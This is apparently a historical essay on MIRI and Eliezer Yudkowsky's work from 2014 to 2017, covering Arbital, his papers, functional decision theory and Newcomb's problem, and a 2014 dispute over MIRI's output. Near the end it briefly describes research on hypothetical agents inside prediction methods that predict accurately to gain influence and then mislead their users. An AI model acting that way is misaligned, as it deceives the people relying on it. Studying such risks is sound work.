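People continued to ask what the unpublished work had achieved. During its 2025 fundraiser, a critic asked MIRI to describe the projects it could safely discuss, with their costs, and to give at least the working hours and general type of the others. An employee replied that MIRI had kept research private for fear of speeding up the development of superintelligence, but that this was not why it published no complete list of its results and spending (MIRI (2025)). The reply corrects one assumption behind the criticism but does not help a donor judge whether the research was worth the money.

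In 2026 MIRI's work is mostly technical governance research and communications. The governance team, which MIRI started in 2024 with two people, studies the technical side of regulating AI and looks for rules that would still work as systems approach superintelligence. In a job advertisement, MIRI described 2026 as a year for trying many new ways of reaching the audience Yudkowsky and Soares gained with their book.

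## Eliezer Yudkowsky's work at MIRI from 2014 to 2017

Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, remained a full-time research fellow and board member while its staff and plans changed. MIRI's tax returns for 2014, 2015 and 2018 list him as director and secretary, where "director" means a board member, not the executive director who ran MIRI. By 2023 he had become chair and head researcher, according to Siviq's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a page compiled from the returns.

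The board had five voting members in 2015: Edwin Evans, who chaired it, Anna Salamon, Matthew Fallshaw, Yudkowsky and apparently Soares. Soares therefore managed Yudkowsky as a researcher, while Yudkowsky sat on the board that had appointed Soares. MIRI paid Yudkowsky more than either executive director. In 2014 he earned $103,120 before benefits, and Muehlhauser earned $67,000.

Yudkowsky was one of MIRI's three core researchers at the start of 2015 and one of six by the end of the year.

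### The novel and the essays

In 2014 Yudkowsky worked with Soares and Fallenstein on the agent foundations agenda. He is not an author of the overview paper, but Soares later said that the three had drafted the agenda together. That October, MIRI's Rob Bensinger wrote that all three would spend the rest of the year on material for the Puerto Rico conference and on introductions for researchers such as Stuart Russell. Bensinger wrote this during an online argument about MIRI, which Scott Alexander (2014) described in *Tumblr on MIRI*.

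In March 2015 Yudkowsky finished *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, the novel he had begun in 2010. Just before the last chapter appeared, MIRI released *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, an edited collection of his blog essays.

Most of this writing was several years old. Yudkowsky had written the essays before 2010. He said he wrote the first 63 of the novel's 122 chapters in his spare time, while drafting a different book about rationality. MIRI counted the essay collection as outreach in its tax return. MIRI's total book sales in 2016 were $13,476, less than 1 per cent of its income.

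### Arbital

Yudkowsky's largest new project in these years was Arbital, a website for explaining difficult subjects that belonged to a for-profit company separate from MIRI. Alexei Andreev, the programmer who built it, told its history in *Arbital postmortem* (2018) after Yudkowsky and two colleagues checked his account.

Yudkowsky proposed the idea in the summer of 2014. Andreev looked at earlier attempts to map knowledge, found that nearly all were defunct, and declined. He changed his mind in January 2015, partly because he thought that at worst he would still have built something useful to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky designed the site and Andreev wrote the code.

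Each page would explain one concept and list the concepts a reader needed first, so that the site could put together a course for each reader. For example, someone learning Bayes' rule, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, could skip the page on odds if she already understood them. Yudkowsky and Andreev also planned to add debates and ratings for pages and users. Yudkowsky's description of the whole design ran to 55 pages.

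Andreev wanted to show people a simple version quickly, but Yudkowsky thought that users could not give meaningful feedback until they had the real product, and that he could tell whether the design was right himself. MIRI received a private version at the end of 2015, but many months passed before anyone there except Yudkowsky started using it.

Two more people joined the company in April 2016, and it focused on mathematics. Andreev feared that a site about AI safety, written mostly by Yudkowsky, would never be widely accepted. Yudkowsky wrote a popular guide to Bayes' rule, and Soares wrote one to logarithms. At its peak, the site had about a dozen regular writers and 50 to 200 readers a day. Most of the readers came from a guide to Bayes' rule that Yudkowsky had written years earlier.

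In August 2016 the company raised $300,000 from about nine investors, most of whom invested because of Yudkowsky. Around the same time, Andreev and his two colleagues took control of the product from him. They often had to wait for his decisions, and he was not in the office with them every day. They rebuilt the site for debates, which also failed to attract enough people. Both colleagues left in 2017, and by the end of the year Andreev had given up on a third version, a blogging platform.

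Andreev thought he should have looked for users much sooner. He had built the site around the needs of Yudkowsky, and very few people write explanations as long and complex as his. A reader with startup experience added that the company could have tested its riskiest assumption, that people would write explanations for free, by asking them to write some before it built anything.

Arbital did work for Yudkowsky's own writing. In *What's up with Arbital?* (2017), Andreev reported that Yudkowsky was still writing about alignment there and relied heavily on its special features. Andreev arranged to give the software to MIRI when he closed the company, and LessWrong imported the site in 2025.

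### Talks, essays and another book

In August 2016 Soares announced that he and Yudkowsky would divide their time between research and explanatory writing, and that Yudkowsky would write about alignment theory. By March 2017, MIRI had a large amount of this material and expected to spend a long time editing it.

Yudkowsky also spoke more to academic audiences. In 2016 he gave a talk, *AI Alignment: Why It's Hard, and Where to Start*, as the distinguished speaker in Stanford's Symbolic Systems programme. He spoke at a New York University conference on the ethics of AI, gave an interview to the science writer John Horgan, and discussed a possible book or recorded dialogue with the author Sam Harris.

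In October 2017 he published the essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, in which he argued that no single event would make everyone agree that such AI was close, so people waiting for a clear signal would wait too long. His book *Inadequate Equilibria*, published in November, is about when a person can reasonably expect to do better than experts and established institutions. It includes a dialogue about startups, and Andreev identified himself as one of the founders in it.

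### His technical papers

Yudkowsky co-wrote four of MIRI's main technical papers from these years. In January 2014 he and five others released the paper on programs that cooperate by proving things about each other. He was the third of four authors on *Corrigibility*, which they presented at a workshop in January 2015, and the second of four on the July 2016 machine learning agenda. His paper with Soares, *Functional Decision Theory*, appeared in October 2017.

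Yudkowsky published much less than his colleagues. Bourgon's review of 2015 listed 21 papers and unpublished results in MIRI's five research areas. Fallenstein's name is on ten of them, Soares's on nine and Yudkowsky's on two. The list includes some work from 2014 and some that came out in 2016.

Authorship is an imperfect measure of Yudkowsky's contribution, because he also supplied ideas for both research agendas. In 2014, Bensinger called him "by far our best FAI [Friendly AI] researcher" but said he was very slow at formal writing, had little stamina and lacked experience with academic style. Bensinger believed a mathematics professor was tutoring him in that style. Bensinger worked for MIRI, so his praise is weaker evidence than his admission that Yudkowsky found papers hard to write.

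### Functional decision theory

Most of Yudkowsky's formal work in this period was on decision theory. Functional decision theory, which he developed with Soares and Fallenstein, slightly modifies an earlier proposal, updateless decision theory. An agent that follows functional decision theory considers what would happen if its way of reasoning produced one answer or another, including wherever someone else has worked through the same reasoning, rather than only what its present action will cause.

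The standard test is Newcomb's problem. A clear box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the closed box or both boxes. Earlier, a predictor studied how you reason and put the million in the closed box only if it expected you to take that box alone. Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever choice people make.

Causal decision theory, the most common view among philosophers who work on the subject, recommends the action with the best effects. The predictor has already filled the closed box or left it empty, and nothing you do now can change that. If p is the probability that the box is full, then:

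- taking both boxes is worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000
- taking the closed box alone is worth $1,000,000 × p

Taking both is better by $1,000 whatever p is, so a causal decision theorist takes both.

Functional decision theory treats p as depending on your reasoning, because the predictor worked out what that reasoning would conclude. The expected winnings are then:

- if your reasoning concludes "take both", 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000
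- if your reasoning concludes "take the closed box alone", 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

An agent that follows the theory takes only the closed box and usually gets a million dollars. Taking one box would still be better with a much less accurate predictor. If the predictor is right with probability a, taking one box is better when 1,000,000a is greater than 1,000,000(1 − a) + 1,000, that is, when a is above 50.05 per cent.

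Evidential decision theory, the other main academic view, also recommends taking only the closed box, because doing so is good evidence that the box is full. The two theories disagree if the predictor ignores how you reason. Suppose it looks only for a gene that you cannot check, and people with the gene happen to take one box 99 per cent of the time. Choosing one box may still be evidence that you have the gene. But your reasoning does not affect your genes or the prediction, so functional decision theory recommends taking both boxes and collecting the extra $1,000.

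Defenders of causal decision theory have a good reply to the original problem. A friend who could see inside the closed box would advise you to take both boxes, whether it was full or empty. They think the predictor just rewards people for being irrational. Defenders of functional decision theory answer that the predictor rewards a choice, regardless of how people arrive at it, and that a theory of good choices should not reliably leave its followers poorer.

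The theory is hard to turn into a program. To calculate the $11,000 above, an agent that will take one box has to work out what would happen if its reasoning concluded that it should take both. Garrabrant's conjecture about proof lengths failed to solve this problem in 2015. In Newcomb's problem, a person can see what depends on the agent's reasoning and calculate the payoff by hand. MIRI had no general method for a program to do this itself, and its researchers were still working on the question in 2017.

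MIRI's approach also fitted poorly into academic philosophy. Its researchers asked how to program a robot to solve these problems reliably, while philosophers more often asked which choice seemed reasonable. In October 2016 MIRI acknowledged that no leading decision theorist had significantly endorsed its work in public. Functional decision theory gives a clear account of what a good decision depends on, but unlike logical induction, it did not come with an algorithm that works even in principle.

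### The dispute over fan fiction

The argument Alexander described in October 2014 began with su3su2u1, a Tumblr user who had a physics doctorate and worked in machine learning. This user called MIRI "primarily a fanfic and blog-post producing organization". Alexander, who had done odd jobs for MIRI some years earlier, challenged this on his blog.

The critic counted six peer-reviewed papers and 13 conference presentations in MIRI's history, and said that most physics students publish about that many on their own in half the time. Few researchers outside a small circle cited the work. Alexander replied that MIRI had mainly been an outreach organisation until 2013 and had done that job very well. For example, the leading AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, included three pages on the possibility that success in AI could end the human race, and cited Yudkowsky. MIRI was also working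 in a new field, with few people who could cite anyone.

The critic was unconvinced, because the institute's speakers had been describing Friendly AI research as its main purpose well before 2013. The critic also argued that if the outreach was meant to get AI researchers working on the problem, citations were a more direct test of its success than endorsements from famous people.

By the end, the two sides largely agreed that MIRI had published too little. The critic was right about its past research but exaggerated the fan fiction, since the novel was one employee's project. The complaint about blog posts is fairer, because in 2014 MIRI produced 14 technical papers and reports but also published 15 strategy analyses and 54 expert interviews, mostly on its blog.

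Within two years the description was clearly out of date. In 2016 MIRI spent $1,149,941 on its research programme and $105,570 on outreach, which included research workshops. Its researchers and associates also had two papers that year at UAI, a leading AI conference. Alexander's explanation that MIRI had only recently turned to mathematics was therefore mostly right, but the critic had also asked whether AI researchers were using the ideas, and more papers did not show that they were. Open Philanthropy's advisers mostly doubted that the ideas would help with safety.

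The criticism applies more to Yudkowsky than to MIRI. He wrote few papers. His best-known publications of 2015 were a novel and a book of blog essays, and he put a lot of work into a website for explanations. But explaining alignment was part of his job, at least from 2016, and few other people could do it as well as he could.

It is harder to say how much paid time he spent on the fiction. Alexander wrote that employees could do what they liked in their own time, but he thought MIRI had once given Yudkowsky a couple of weeks to work on the novel as outreach. Yudkowsky's remark about spare time covers only the first half of the book.

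No public record shows how Yudkowsky divided his time. MIRI's staff kept rough track of their hours, which averaged between 40 and 50 a week in 2016, but MIRI did not publish figures for individuals and warned that the numbers meant little for researchers. It guessed that the whole organisation spent about six hours on research for every hour on outreach. The tax returns list Yudkowsky as full-time. Neither they nor Andreev's history gives the hours he spent on Arbital.

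### Did the new staff follow him?

Yudkowsky had done much to define the subject that the researchers who joined MIRI in 2015 would study. He and Marcello Herreshoff had described the Löbian obstacle in 2013, and according to MIRI's staff page, his work in mathematical logic "heavily shaped MIRI's research agenda".

The newcomers found their own approaches to the agenda's problems. Soares had listed logical uncertainty as a big open problem before Garrabrant joined, but Garrabrant thought of logical induction, on his walk to work. In the spring of 2017, Taylor, Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat were studying a question that did not fit well under any heading in the 2014 agenda. Some ideal prediction methods consider every possible program, and a few of those programs might contain agents with their own goals. Such an agent could predict accurately for a while to gain influence and then mislead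 whoever relied on it.

Soares encouraged this independence. In October 2016 he said that the ideal MIRI researcher has a personal view of how to solve the whole alignment problem and chooses work accordingly. He credited the machine learning agenda to Taylor, LaVictoire and Critch, and did not mention that Yudkowsky was also an author. He also said that MIRI's methods and intuitions still had "a MIRI-ish character". He was speaking during a fundraiser and had reason to present his new staff as original thinkers. But Taylor also said she chose her own problems in her account of 2017, which was much less flattering to MIRI.

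Yudkowsky had more influence over which programmes MIRI kept. MIRI credited the ideas in its 2017 strategy to Soares and did not name Yudkowsky. But when MIRI turned away from that research in December 2020, Soares said the reason was that "neither Eliezer nor I" had enough hope in it. MIRI quoted the passage in 2024. Soares did not say what the other researchers thought. Yudkowsky then returned to arguing in public about the dangers of AI, most prominently in the book he and Soares published in 2025.
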